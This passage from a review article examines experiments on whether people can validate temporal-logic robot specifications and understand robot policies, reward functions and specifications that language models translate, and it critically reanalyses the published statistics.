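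The objection is therefore a good reason to use formal methods, but it does little to support the claim that formulas are interpretable. If experts need software to find out what a short formula permits, the formula's advantage is that a machine can check it. The objection also doesn't explain why the 13 experts were so confident in a task they had seldom practised. An expert who feels sure after reading a specification has little reason to run the model checker.

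## Does constructing example behaviours help people judge a specification?

Only one experiment has tested this, and drawing example runs did not detectably improve people's judgments. Hurley and colleagues found in 2024 that people who only read specifications judged 62% of them correctly, compared with 66% for people who also drew runs and 67% for people whose drawings a program checked. The groups were so small that the experiment could have missed a useful benefit. But people who misjudged a faulty specification tended to have drawn its runs correctly, which suggests that drawing runs and finding faults are different skills.

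### Why drawing might help

Someone who approves specification B after picturing one direct route to the goal never comes across a run that loses. Having to draw several runs takes longer and might lead them to try a less obvious one. Hurley and colleagues call this active learning, a teaching method in which students do something with the material and think about what they are doing. (Machine learning has a different technique with the same name.)

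Hurley and colleagues had good reason to expect constructing examples to help. They cite a 2014 analysis of 225 studies of science and engineering courses, which found that active learning improved students' performance and reduced failure rates. *Little Tricky Logic* makes a similar case for teaching LTL, because research on misconceptions suggests that direct instruction alone is unlikely to remove them. But most of the strong results for active learning come from courses lasting a semester or more. Hurley and colleagues met each participant only once, and earlier single-session studies had mixed results.

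### Specifications written as coordinates

Most of the 55 adults came from the same MIT volunteer pool as in 2023, and the researchers recruited a few others by email for their expertise in formal methods. Each participant was paid $15, plus $2 for every correct answer. After videos, a tutorial and practice questions, each participant judged ten specifications, each with its own map. The game had the same rules as in the worked example.

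Participants had two possible answers, valid or invalid. Some run satisfied every specification, so none was impossible like specification C.

The specifications had 43 to 97 symbols and tree depths of 3 to 5, so most were longer than those in the 2023 experiment. Words such as ALWAYS, EVENTUALLY, AND and NOT replaced the operator symbols, but the specifications kept the structure of formulas. Hurley and colleagues did not translate them into ordinary sentences because Vinter and Loomes had found that natural language encourages people to fall back on everyday reasoning.

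They also described positions by coordinates instead of distances. If participants had seen "distance to opponent > 1", they could have matched the phrase to the rules of the game without thinking about the map. Suppose that X counts columns from the left of the small map and Y counts rows from the bottom, both starting at 1. Specification A could then look like this:

```
ALWAYS from time 0 to time 30
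    ((X < 4 OR Y > 1) AND (X < 5 OR Y > 2))
AND
EVENTUALLY from time 0 to time 30
    (X = 5 AND Y = 5)
```

This illustrative version permits exactly the same runs as A on that map. The second line keeps the robot off the opponent's square and the two squares next to it, but the reader has to look at the map to see that. Changing the 4 to a 5 would let the robot enter the square to the opponent's left and make the specification invalid.

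### With and without drawing

People in the control group only read each specification and gave an answer. They had scratch paper, and Hurley and colleagues acknowledge that some may have sketched runs on it or traced them on the screen with a finger.

The other two groups had to steer the robot around the map and save the runs before they could answer. An answer of "valid" required three runs that satisfied the specification and won, and an answer of "invalid" required one run that satisfied it and lost.

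Only the losing run proves that B is invalid, because a valid specification permits no losing runs. Someone who thinks B is valid can draw three safe direct routes, have the robot wait at the goal after each, and then submit the wrong answer.

One of the two drawing groups got no feedback on whether its runs satisfied the specification. For the other group, a runtime monitor checked each run against the formula, which needs far less computation than a model checker's search through every possible run. If a run broke the specification, the participant got a hint and had to try again. After three failed attempts in a row, participants could give up and guess, but the researchers counted these guesses as wrong.

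A losing run that passes the monitor's check proves that the specification is faulty, so a rejection based on that run is trustworthy. An approval can't be confirmed in this way, because no number of winning runs that pass can prove that the specification is correct.

### Accuracy and time

| | Control | Drawing, no feedback | Drawing, with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 17 | 18 | 16 |
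| Excluded for giving up | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Analysed | 13 | 15 | 15 |
| Accuracy (mean ± standard deviation) | 62% ± 13% | 66% ± 16% | 67% ± 16% |
| Average time | 19.9 minutes | 36.3 minutes | 40.4 minutes |

Four more people did the drawing task without feedback while thinking aloud, but Hurley and colleagues excluded their answers from the analysis. Overall accuracy was 65%, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points.

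Every group did significantly better than the 50% expected from guessing, but accuracy did not differ significantly among the three groups, even though the drawing groups spent about twice as long on the task. Hurley and colleagues consider 60% to 70% accuracy unacceptable for most practical uses of automation.

### Could the experiment have missed a benefit?

With about 15 people in each group and a standard deviation of 15 points, only a large benefit would have been likely to show up:

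```
standard error of a difference   =  15 × √(1/15 + 1/15)  ≈  5.5 points
difference detectable four times
in five                          ≈  2.9 × 5.5            ≈  16 points
```

The monitored group scored five points higher than the control group. The margin of error is about 11 points, so the true effect could be anywhere from a loss of about six points to a gain of about 16. Reliably detecting a true five-point gain would have required about 140 people in each group. The result is good evidence that one session of drawing does not turn poor judges into reliable ones, but only weak evidence that drawing has no effect.

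Ten questions are also too few to measure one person's ability well. If everyone had the same 65% chance of getting each question right, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of √(0.65 × 0.35 / 10), or about 15 percentage points. Luck could therefore account for all the spread the researchers observed. In the 2023 experiment, which had 30 questions, the spread was more than twice what luck would produce. People in the 2024 experiment may still have differed in ability, but the differences would be hard to detect from their scores.

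The scoring may have hidden part of a benefit. When participants gave up on a question and then guessed, the researchers counted the guess as wrong. This happened only in the monitored group, on eight of 160 questions. If half of those guesses were right, counting them as correct would have raised that group's accuracy by about 2.5 percentage points.

The exclusions may also have favoured the control group. Hurley and colleagues decided after the experiment which participants had given up, and they used different criteria for different groups. They excluded controls who averaged less than a minute per question, and people in the drawing groups who averaged less than two minutes. They also excluded people who drew without feedback and submitted extremely short, meaningless runs on at least three questions, and people with the monitor who chose to give up on at least three. This removed 24%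 of the controls but 6% of the monitored group. If the eight excluded people had each scored 50%, including them would have made accuracy about 59% for the controls, 63% for the group without feedback and 66% for the monitored group. The gap between the control and monitored groups would then be about seven points, still well within the margin of error.

### An inconsistency in the published statistics

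Hurley and colleagues compared the three groups using an analysis of variance. Its statistic, F, is larger when the group averages differ more than expected from the variation within groups. They report F(2, 42) = 0.0804 with p = 0.453, but these figures are inconsistent, since an F of 0.0804 would give p ≈ 0.92. The most likely explanation is a misplaced decimal point, because an F of 0.804 would give p ≈ 0.45.

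The numbers in brackets also don't match the groups in the table. The second should be the number of people minus the number of groups, so 42 implies 45 people, but the table includes only 43. Recalculating F from the published averages and standard deviations gives about 0.4, with p ≈ 0.66, and rounding cannot fully explain the difference from 0.804. Perhaps the researchers ran the test on a slightly different set of participants.

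The figures are the same in the July 2024 preprint by Hurley and colleagues and in the version published at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. All three p-values are far above 0.05, so the difference is not significant whichever one is right.

### What people drew

In the group without feedback, 34% of the runs broke the specification, although the instructions asked for runs that satisfied it and this was always possible. Some missed a time limit by a single step, others ignored parts of the specification, and some were too short to be meaningful. In the monitored group, the monitor rejected 108 of 506 runs, or 21%. Feedback may have helped people follow specifications, or people may only have taken more care because they would have to try again after a bad run. Their judgements were hardly any more accurate in either case.

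Hurley and colleagues also compared runs with answers in the group without feedback. When a specification was valid, right answers were more likely than wrong ones to come with runs that satisfied it. The rules of the task almost guarantee this result, because the wrong answer, "invalid", requires a losing run that satisfies the specification, and no such run exists for a valid specification.

For faulty specifications, wrong answers were more likely than right ones to come with runs that satisfied the specification. This makes sense for a specification like B. People who wrongly approve it need only winning runs, which are easy to find, while people who rightly reject it need one that satisfies every clause and still loses.

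Some people therefore gave the right answer without finding the fault. Suppose a participant rejects B after drawing a run in which the robot stands next to the opponent at step 5. "Invalid" is the right answer, but the run breaks B's safety clause, so it doesn't show that B is faulty, and the monitor would have rejected it. The 66% accuracy of the group without feedback may overstate how many faults they understood.

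People who drew satisfying runs and then approved a faulty specification understood it well enough to follow it, at least for those runs, but not well enough to judge everything it allowed. Hurley and colleagues suggest that drawing may have focused people's attention too much on a small part of what a specification permits. Their procedure may have encouraged this, because anyone inclined to approve a specification had to look for winning runs, not losing ones.

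One participant found a better approach, which was to imagine that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught. If the robot could not get caught, the participant checked whether it could fail to reach the goal in time. This approach quickly exposes the fault in B, because the robot has to keep its distance only until step 10 and can then walk into the opponent. Six participants described the two ways of losing in some form, but Hurley and colleagues do not report whether these six scored better than the others.

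Drawing was also unpleasant for some people. Fourteen participants said they were confused or frustrated, and one called the task "mind boggling". Eight of the 14 had drawn runs without feedback, five were in the control group and only one had used the monitor. Hurley and colleagues think that people without feedback found the extra work unrewarding, whereas the monitor's hints and accepted runs encouraged those who used it. A monitor may therefore be worth including in a longer course even if it does not improve accuracy in one session.

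### Validity, expertise and confidence

Unlike in 2023, whether a specification was valid had no significant effect on accuracy. However, with 430 answers, the researchers could reliably have detected only an accuracy gap of about 13 percentage points or more between valid and faulty specifications, even if the answers were independent and split evenly between the two kinds.

The drawing rule may also have offset a tendency to approve. Answering "invalid" required drawing one run instead of three, so people in a hurry could finish sooner by choosing it. The control group had no such incentive, so its answers would be the fairest comparison with the 2023 results, but it had only 13 people, who gave 130 answers. The experiment therefore doesn't confirm the affirmation bias, but it also gives little reason to think the bias was an accident of the first experiment.

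Length and nesting had no significant effect either, although four participants mentioned trouble with nested operators. Only 32% of answers to the hardest question were correct. It contained a negation, but people did about as well as usual on other questions that contained negations and were neither longer nor more deeply nested. Something specific to that question must have made it hard, but Hurley and colleagues could not identify it.

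Familiarity with formal methods made no significant difference. Only seven participants had a familiarity rating above three out of five, after the researchers lowered the self-ratings of people who had misunderstood the term. With so few experts, the experiment could easily have missed an advantage as modest as the one experts had in the 2023 study.

Experience in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) had a correlation of 0.599 with accuracy in the control group (p = 0.030), but this was not significant under the stricter threshold of 0.016 that the researchers used to account for multiple comparisons. The relationship looked weaker in the drawing groups. Drawing may help people with less technical experience catch up, but Hurley and colleagues note that the control group had too few such people to test this.

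Drawing did not clearly improve people's ability to tell when they were right. Average confidence was similar in all three groups, and no group was significantly more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. The group without feedback came closest to a significant difference (p = 0.040, against the same threshold of 0.016), which Hurley and colleagues consider promising.

People with more STEM experience were more confident, and this correlation was stronger when they were wrong (r = 0.530) than when they were right (r = 0.320). STEM experience did not significantly predict accuracy in the experiment as a whole, so it is hard to accept Hurley and colleagues' claim that better performance justified the greater confidence of people with more STEM experience.

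### Is 65% an improvement on 45%?

The rise from 45% in the first experiment to 65% in the second looks like progress, but much of it comes from the number of possible answers. Guessing earns 50% with two answers, but only 33% with the three offered in 2023. A simple way to adjust for this is to suppose that people know the answer to a share k of the questions and guess the rest at random:

```
2023:   k + (1 − k)/3  =  0.45     so   k ≈ 0.18
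2024:   k + (1 − k)/2  =  0.65     so   k = 0.30
```

On this rough model, the gap shrinks from 20 points to 12. The remaining 12 points could have several causes. The researchers excluded people who had given up, showed operators as words, and used no impossible specifications. But the specifications were longer and used coordinates, which should have made the task harder. The games and participants also differed. The control group drew nothing and still scored 62%, so drawing cannot account for most of the difference between the two experiments.

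### Letting people choose between specifications

Both teams end by proposing better ways to validate specifications. Siu and colleagues suggest asking people which of several specifications is valid, and other researchers have since built tools that extend this idea. People using these tools see a run that one candidate specification permits and another forbids, and judge whether the run is acceptable, instead of comparing formulas.

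For specifications A and B, such a run could be one where the robot waits in its corner for ten steps and then walks into the opponent, which A forbids and B permits. The software finds this run, so a person only has to judge it. Someone who knows nothing about temporal logic can see that the robot should not do this, and that answer eliminates B.

Cunha and Macedo (2025), in *Synthesizing Test Cases for Narrowing Specification Candidates*, describe software that produces a set of such test cases. Once the user has marked each one as desirable or not, at most one candidate specification remains. One of their two algorithms keeps the set as small as possible.

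*Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages* (Prasad, Austen and colleagues, 2026) presents a similar tool called PICK. A user describes the desired expression in words, a language model proposes several formal versions, and the user judges examples on which those versions give different results. PICK works for LTL, access-control rules and regular expressions, which are patterns for searching text. Prasad and colleagues try to keep the number of questions low, because people tire and make more mistakes as they answer more of them. In their experiments with users, PICK was a significant improvement over showing people the candidate expressions themselves.

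That is encouraging evidence for judging examples instead of formulas. But these tools look for examples on which the candidates disagree. If every candidate lacked a safety clause after step 10, they would all permit the walk into the opponent, so the tools would not look for that example. Prasad and colleagues report that PICK also helps people notice when none of the candidates is right, but people can still miss a shared fault if no example reveals it.

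Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, reduce this risk by starting from up to 5.1 million candidate formulas in a version of LTL for finite runs. (Their "active learning" is the machine learning technique.) The user accepts or rejects runs and can also answer questions in plain language, such as whether something required is missing. In their example, a robot has to deliver each object before picking up another. The user rejects a run with two pickups in a row followed by a delivery, which rules out a formula that requires only that a delivery follow each pickup.

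The experiments covered 36 target formulas. When the software compared all the remaining candidates, it always found a formula equivalent to the target, and it needed fewer than seven questions on average after an initial ten runs. But a simulated teacher gave the answers, so the experiments don't show that people can answer the questions reliably. A person might misjudge a run, and one mistake could eliminate the right formula because the software discards every formula that conflicts with an answer.

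### Showing people edge cases

Siu and colleagues also suggested showing example runs beside a specification. Judging by the runs that people drew in 2024, this could be risky, because ordinary successful runs could simply reassure readers. Hurley and colleagues propose using software to generate edge cases, in which the robot satisfies the specification but does something people do not want.

Software cannot search for these directly unless someone has already told it what people want. Hurley and colleagues suggest using robustness, the margin by which a run satisfies a formula. The software would generate a varied set of runs that only just satisfy the specification, and a person would look at them.

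For Specification B, searching for runs with low margins could work only some of the time. The losing run that touches the goal and then heads back down the right-hand side has a margin of one on the safety clause, the smallest possible for a run that satisfies the clause, so the search could find it. But the losing run that waits in its corner has a margin of three, so the search would probably miss it. Many harmless runs also have a margin of one, such as a run that passes two squares from the opponent early on and then stays at the goal.

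Researchers use robustness to choose which runs to watch. *SPECOLA* (2026) describes a tool that scores simulated robots against STL specifications. In its case studies, watching a few runs chosen by score gave the researchers insights they would have missed from the success rate alone. However, the tool is meant for researchers evaluating robots, and the case studies do not test whether lay users can find faults in a specification.

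### Longer training and practised readers

Hurley and colleagues recommend studies with several sessions, because active learning may need more than one to have an effect. *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) presents an automated tutor that could support longer training in LTL. The tutor adapts its exercises to each learner's mistakes. It assumes a basic understanding of logic and focuses on the meaning of the operators.

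*Eventually, Understanding*, a talk about this research by Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2026), contrasts two readings of "x until y". When y becomes true, x may stay true under the first reading, which LTL uses, but must stop being true under the second. Practice could correct a misunderstanding like that, but a reader of B can know exactly what ALWAYS means and still fail to ask what happens after step 10. To help with validation, a course would also need exercises in searching for losing runs.

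Both teams suggest looking at people who already do this kind of work, such as auditors, quality-assurance staff, lawyers, compliance officers and forensic accountants. A tax lawyer, for example, routinely looks for arrangements that follow the wording of a rule but defeat its purpose, just as a losing run satisfies specification B but defeats its purpose.

No one appears to have tested how well people who habitually look for loopholes understand temporal logic. If they did well, it would suggest that this habit matters more than knowing the notation. Hurley and colleagues also suggest training or prompting ordinary readers to look for edge cases, which would be easier to try. An experimenter could tell one group to imagine that the robot wants to lose, and compare its answers with those of a group not told this.

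## Does seeing a robot's decision rules help people predict it and work with it?

Seeing a robot's decision rules can help people predict what it will do next, but has not reliably helped them work with it. In one pair of experiments, a display of the rules improved the predictions of people who only watched the robot. When other people built something with the same robot, the display did not speed up the slower participants, and the faster ones took longer when they had an explanation. People's opinions of the explanations often didn't match these results.

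A teammate usually needs to know what the robot will do next, not whether every behaviour it could produce is acceptable. Most experiments on this question have shown people a robot's policy or reward function rather than a temporal logic specification, so they provide only indirect evidence about formal task specifications.

### How a policy differs from a specification

A policy gives the robot an action for each situation, or a probability for each of several actions, while a specification leaves the route open, as the small map showed. Under specification A, the robot can wait in its corner until step 22, when the goal is eight steps away and eight steps remain. A teammate who knew the policy was "go up if you can, otherwise go right" could predict the whole route.

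If people gain little from seeing a policy, a specification is unlikely to help them more with the robot's next action. It could help them more with planning ahead. Suppose that a hospital robot has to satisfy this formula during an eight-hour shift, with time in minutes:

```
G[0,480](call  ⇒  F[0,10](at ward))
```

A nurse who reads the specification correctly knows that the robot will reach the ward within ten minutes of any call, whichever route it takes. To learn this from the policy, the nurse would have to work through the robot's journey turn by turn.

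### Predicting what the robot will do

Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022) tested prediction in *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*. They had 48 people watch a human player and a computer-controlled robot in Minecraft, a video game about gathering materials and building. Each person watched about ten minutes of play with no explanation, ten with a short status phrase such as "Mine Andesite Stone", and ten with decision trees of the robot's rules. One tree covered how the robot guessed what the human was doing, and the other how it chose its own action. Each had four possible outcomes. An illustrative tree of that size might be:

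```
Is the human building?
├── yes:  Is there enough wood in the chest?
│         ├── yes:  mine stone
│         └── no:   chop wood
└── no:   Does the robot have an axe?
          ├── yes:  craft planks
          └── no:   craft an axe
```

The phrase "mine stone" shows a viewer only what the robot is doing now, while the tree also lets the viewer work out that the robot will start chopping wood when the chest runs low.

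The researchers interrupted the game every two minutes to ask multiple-choice questions about perception, comprehension and projection, the levels that Sanneman and Shah's framework also uses. The explanations made no significant difference to perception, probably because viewers could already see both players' screens. Both explanations improved comprehension, and the tree improved it more.

Participants answered projection questions about what the robot would do next, what it would do if the situation changed, and what would have to be true for it to take a helpful action. Only the tree significantly improved these answers compared with no explanation (p < 0.05). The improvement was probably modest, since the published statistics imply that explanation type accounted for about 8% of the variation in projection scores after removing differences between people. The researchers designed the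 small trees by hand, so the result may not apply to the larger trees that software learns.

In *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024) compared four formats for explaining a policy. They recruited 231 people online and showed them a simulated self-driving car on a three-lane highway. Each person watched four eight-second clips and chose the car's next set of actions from five options. They then answered the same questions again with the car's policy in front of them, shown as a decision tree, a basic text, a simplified and indented text, or a program made of if-else statements. All four formats contained the same rules, which came from a tree three questions deep.

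People who saw the tree got more of the four questions right than people who saw text, by an estimated 1.26 questions over the simplified text and 1.14 over the basic text. The true advantage over the simplified text could be anywhere from about half a question to two questions, which is still a substantial benefit from changing only the format.

Tambwekar and Gombolay also calculated a score that took confidence into account:

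```
score  =  Σ (confidence × result) after the explanation
          −  Σ (confidence × result) before it
```

The result, 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, is multiplied by confidence, which runs from 0.2 to 1. Someone who goes from a wrong answer with confidence 0.8 to a right one with confidence 1 gains 1.8 points on that question. Someone who was right both times but whose confidence rose from 0.4 to 1 gains 0.6 points without predicting any better. On this score, the tree beat the simplified text by 2.5 points and the program beat it by 1.4. The plain count of right answers is better evidence that the tree improved prediction.

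No group answered the questions a second time without an explanation, so some of the improvement between the two attempts could come from practice. The formats can still be compared with each other, since every group had the same practice, but the experiment didn't measure how much a text explanation improved people's predictions compared with no explanation.

To predict the car's next action, a reader only has to follow one branch of the tree from a known situation, which is much easier than judging every run that a specification permits. This may explain why trees had an advantage here but led to similar accuracy as text in the 2023 STL experiment.

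Trees may also suit some people better than others. Having little experience of computer science shifted prediction scores in favour of the simplified text over the tree and the program. Only 46 of the 231 participants reported any computer science experience. The reported estimates don't show conclusively which format is best for people with the least experience, who most resemble lay users of a robot.

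### Working with the robot

Predicting a robot better helps a teammate only if the benefit outweighs the attention it takes. In their other Minecraft experiment, Paleja and colleagues had 30 people, all with at least 20 hours' experience of the game, build a house of 89 parts with the robot, which could gather materials and make some items but couldn't build. Each person first built the house alone, then built it three more times with the robot, with either no explanation, the status phrase or the tree.

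The researchers divided participants by how fast they had built the house alone, calling the 13 slower builders "novices" and the 17 faster ones "experts". These labels refer to speed at Minecraft, not to knowledge of robots or logic. Novices finished significantly faster with the status phrase than with the tree or no explanation, and the tree gave them no significant benefit over no explanation. Experts took significantly longer with an explanation than without one.

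Paleja and colleagues suggest that the experts already had a good enough idea of what the robot would do, so reading about it took them more time than it saved. Another result supports this explanation. Experts who saw only the robot's rules for choosing its own actions were faster than those who also saw its estimate of what they were doing.

This explanation is plausible, but the groups were small, and the researchers divided people into experts and novices only after noticing two clusters in their building times. The slowdown among experts was only just significant (t = 2.09, p ≈ 0.04). The experiment is worth repeating with the division fixed in advance. Different people took part in the prediction experiment, so we also can't tell whether those who predicted the robot best worked best with it.

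In *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems*, Paleja, Chang and colleagues (2024) came closer to isolating the effect of seeing the rules. They had 50 people play a cooking game with a computer-controlled teammate, with four rounds in each of two kitchens. In one kitchen, a barrier forced the two players to pass ingredients to each other. In the other, they could work separately but earned more for soups that combined their ingredients.

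Two groups of ten had the same teammate, whose policy never changed. Only one group saw the teammate's decision tree between rounds. Seeing the tree made no significant difference to the team's score in either kitchen.

This is a fair comparison but weak evidence. With ten people in each group, the experiment was likely to detect a difference only if it was very large, about 1.3 standard deviations or more. People also had little to learn from the trees. After software removed redundant branches, one tree had two possible outcomes and the other had three, so people could probably work out most of the rules by playing.

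A third group could edit the tree after each round. In the kitchen where cooperation was optional, its members improved over the four rounds and scored significantly higher in the final round than people who could only look at the tree. But editing also changed the teammate, so they may have scored higher because they understood it better or because it had become a better teammate. People familiar with decision trees also improved more than others in that kitchen.

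The highest scores generally came from teams with a neural network, whose rules nobody could see. In the kitchen with the barrier, these teams did significantly better than every other group. In the other kitchen, they beat every group except the one that could edit the tree. But the network was already a stronger player. With simulated partners, it had averaged 403 points in the first kitchen and 295 in the second, while the tree-based teammate averaged 315 and 171. The experiment shows that a skilled teammate with hidden rules can be more useful than a weaker one with visible rules, but not that hiding the rules helped.

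### What people thought of the explanations

In the Minecraft building experiment, participants rated the robot with the tree as more intelligent and a better teammate than the robot with no explanation, and felt closer to it. But the tree did not help novices build faster, and explanations slowed experts down. Participants believed they were working with three different robots, but all three ran the same program, so the tree raised the ratings without any change in how the robot chose its actions.

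Trust ratings also rose when people saw the tree, but Paleja and colleagues report this result only for the 15 people who saw the simpler version of each display. It would be worrying if people relied more on a robot after seeing its rules but didn't work with it any better. The experiment did not test this directly, because trust ratings don't measure how much people relied on the robot.

In the cooking game's kitchen where the barrier forced people to cooperate, teams with the neural network scored much higher, but participants' ratings of the different kinds of teammate did not differ significantly. In the other kitchen, Paleja and colleagues found that people generally gave better ratings to teammates that performed better.

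In the driving experiment, people rated the simplified text as significantly more useful than the tree, even though they made better predictions with the tree. People also preferred text in the 2023 STL experiment, but with no detectable loss of accuracy. Each person in the driving experiment saw only one format, and people who had used both might have noticed that the tree worked better.

The program had the opposite problem from the text. It did fairly well on the confidence-weighted score, but people rated it the hardest format to use. In an earlier version of the article, *Towards Reconciling Usability and Usefulness of Explainable AI Methodologies*, Tambwekar and Gombolay (2023) quote a participant who found the program "functionally useless". They also warn that people used the explanations only briefly and had nothing at stake if the simulated car crashed. Participants' preferences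 might change after months with a real car.

Experience with the car can also change people's opinions of it without changing what they understand. Before the questions, people in half of the conditions watched a video that ended in a crash, and people in the other half watched the same policy drive the car safely to the finish line. Those who saw the crash had a significantly worse attitude towards the car, but their prediction scores were not significantly different.

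### Knowing what a robot values

An explanation can also describe what the robot is trying to achieve. In *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022), Sanneman and Shah tested ways of explaining a reward function. When the reward depended on more features, people understood it less well and had a higher mental workload. Showing them the reward function directly worked well at every level of complexity, but complete or nearly complete information was associated with a higher workload.

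Abstractions, which replace detailed features with broader concepts, were the next best approach. For complex rewards, abstractions were associated with lower workload and better ratings. This fits the finding that novices in Minecraft benefited from a short phrase but not from a complete tree. Grouping a long formula into named parts, as Luo and Liu did, might similarly help with specifications.

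Even complete knowledge of a reward function may not be enough to predict a robot. Suppose that a hospital robot has this reward:

```
reward  =  10 × (delivery made)  −  1 × (minutes taken)
           −  4 × (people disturbed)

quiet corridor:  9 minutes, nobody disturbed      10 − 9 − 0  =  1
busy corridor:   4 minutes, one person disturbed  10 − 4 − 4  =  2
```

A nurse might remember that disturbing a person counts four times as much as a minute of delay, and expect the robot to take the quiet corridor. But the busy corridor has the higher reward, so the robot takes it.

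In *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, Sanneman and Shah (2021) proposed tests that would detect this gap. Two of them ask people which features matter to the robot and how much. The other two ask people to choose the best of several trajectories and to demonstrate the best one themselves. Their score for a demonstration is:

```
1  −  (best possible reward − reward of the demonstration)
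      / best possible reward
```

The nurse would get full marks for naming the features and their weights, but would score only 1 − (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5 for a demonstration along the quiet corridor.

Sanneman (2023) found evidence of the same division in her doctoral thesis, *Transparent Value Alignment*. She tested four measures of how closely a person's idea of the reward matched the robot's, and a statistical analysis separated the results into two components: knowing the features and their weights, and choosing the same behaviour as the robot. Asking people about a robot's features and weights therefore can't replace asking them what it will do.

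With a specification, the nurse can skip some of this arithmetic. If it forbids the robot to disturb anyone, no amount of time saved can outweigh that clause, so the nurse can rule out the robot taking the busy corridor whenever people are in it.

### Explanations that use temporal logic

*Generating Justifications for Norm-Related Agent Decisions* (2019) presents software that explains the behaviour of an agent that follows temporal logic rules. When a user asks why the agent did something, the software answers in English by comparing the action with an alternative and citing the rules.

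One rule for the office robot described earlier was G (busy ⇒ ¬conference), which forbids entering the conference room while it is busy. If a colleague asked why the robot had gone round the room, a suitable answer would be that crossing it would have broken this rule. The colleague could then predict that the robot would go round again the next time the room was busy. The answer would help less in predicting what the robot does when the room is free, because the rule then permits it either to enter or to stay out.

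Asking people about a new case can show whether they have learned something general from an explanation. *Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Queries* (2023) describes an experiment that did this. Participants saw a plan for a team of robots, an alternative plan that represented a user's question, and an explanation of why the alternative would fail. They then judged whether a further plan was feasible. However, the robots had learned their behaviour, so the experiment did not test whether people could understand a specification that the robots had to follow.

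*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) tested explanations that look more like specifications. Participants saw a table of which robot did which task, with a list of rules about the order of the tasks. The comparison display showed a separate graph of each robot's policy. The rules led to faster answers on some questions, such as those about how likely something was. But software had extracted the rules from behaviour the robots had already learned, so they describe what the robots tend to do rather than defining what they may do, as a specification would.

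*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) used a real robot arm to test whether people give better corrective demonstrations when they learn which features the robot has not understood properly than when they only watch it move. The measure was the quality of the reward function the robot learned from each person's demonstrations. This reflects what the person and the robot achieved together, and doesn't depend on whether the person liked the explanation. But a person who teaches a robot well may not be good at predicting what it will do.

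*Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* tested whether lay users could read and write queries in a version of LTL. It also had people use the query tool to debug an agent, and compared the tool with fixed summaries of the agent's behaviour. Debugging is closer to an engineer's work than a teammate's, because a teammate has to keep working and can't stop to investigate.

### What a direct test would need

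None of these experiments directly tests whether a formal task specification helps a teammate. Those that measured team performance showed people policies, and the two STL experiments measured neither team performance nor predictions of the robot's next action. A direct test would have to give several groups the same robot and task, and change only the information they received:

| What the group sees | What a comparison with this group would show |
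|---|---|
| The robot, with no specification | Whether a specification helps at all |
| The specification as a formula, as English or as a tree | Whether the format matters |
| The robot's policy | How much people lose because a specification leaves choices open |
| A placebo explanation of the same length | Whether the information itself makes a difference |

Studies need a group that sees no specification because people learn a good deal by watching a robot. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports a comparison of several kinds of explanation that included such a group and found benefits from counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have led the agent to act differently. An experiment that only compares formats, like the driving experiment, cannot show whether any of them is better than no specification.

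A specification often permits several next actions, so the prediction questions could ask whether the robot must, may or cannot do something. Suppose the robot is two squares from the opponent at step 12, and participants are asked about it moving next to the opponent at step 13. The correct answer is "cannot" under specification A and "may" under specification B. These answers follow from the formulas alone. Separate questions could ask what the robot will actually do, since a teammate needs to know that.

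To measure joint performance, an experiment should use a task in which people do better if they predict the robot correctly. For example, a nurse with an urgent sample could wait for the hospital robot or carry the sample to the laboratory. Knowing that the robot must arrive within ten minutes of a call would help only if the walk took longer than the wait and delivery together. The experimenter could vary the distances and record how often people made the better choice. Time spent reading would count against them, as it did in Minecraft.

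The same people should answer the prediction questions and do the joint task, preferably answering between rounds so the questions don't interrupt the work. The researchers could then check whether people who understood the specification better also worked better with the robot.

Such an experiment would have to be much larger than those in Minecraft and the cooking game. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between two groups, it would need about 63 people in each:

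```
people per group  ≈  2 × (2.8 / 0.5)²  ≈  63
```

That comes to about 380 people across the three formats and the other three groups in the table, and more if the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

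## Can lay users check specifications that language models write for them?

Language models can translate an instruction in ordinary language into temporal logic, so lay users no longer have to write the formula. But someone still has to check whether the formula matches what the user meant. Researchers have measured how often the models translate correctly, but have much less evidence on whether a lay user would notice a wrong translation.

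### From an instruction to a plan

Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ConformalNL2LTL*, report a mistake that a language model made with the instruction "Go to monument 3, take a picture and stay there". In a typical system, the instruction would pass through these steps:

```
1  Instruction     "Go to monument 3, take a picture and stay there"
2  Propositions    monument3 = the robot is near monument 3
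                   photo     = the robot takes a picture
3  Formula         F(monument3 ∧ photo) ∧ G monument3
4  Syntax check    passes
5  APPROVAL        a person judges whether the formula matches the intent
6  Planning        software finds a run that satisfies the formula
7  Execution       the robot carries out the run
```

The formula in step 3 is the model's mistake. It has a bracket in the wrong place:

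```
Wanted       F(monument3 ∧ photo ∧ G monument3)
Generated    F(monument3 ∧ photo) ∧ G monument3
```

The intended formula requires the robot to take a picture at the monument and stay there from then on. In the generated formula, "always" applies from the start of the run, so the robot must be at the monument at every step.

Both formulas follow the rules of LTL, so the syntax check can't tell them apart. If the robot starts somewhere else, the planner will find that no run satisfies the generated formula, and the mistake will probably come to light before the robot moves. But suppose that the model then tries to repair the formula like this:

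```
Repaired     F(monument3 ∧ photo) ∧ F G monument3
```

This illustrative repair requires the robot to take the picture and eventually settle at the monument. The planner can satisfy it, but the robot may take the picture, drive off for an hour and then come back. No later step would reveal the problem, because this behavior satisfies the formula. Only a person at step 5 who knows what the user wanted and understands what the formula permits can catch it.

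### What translation systems show the user

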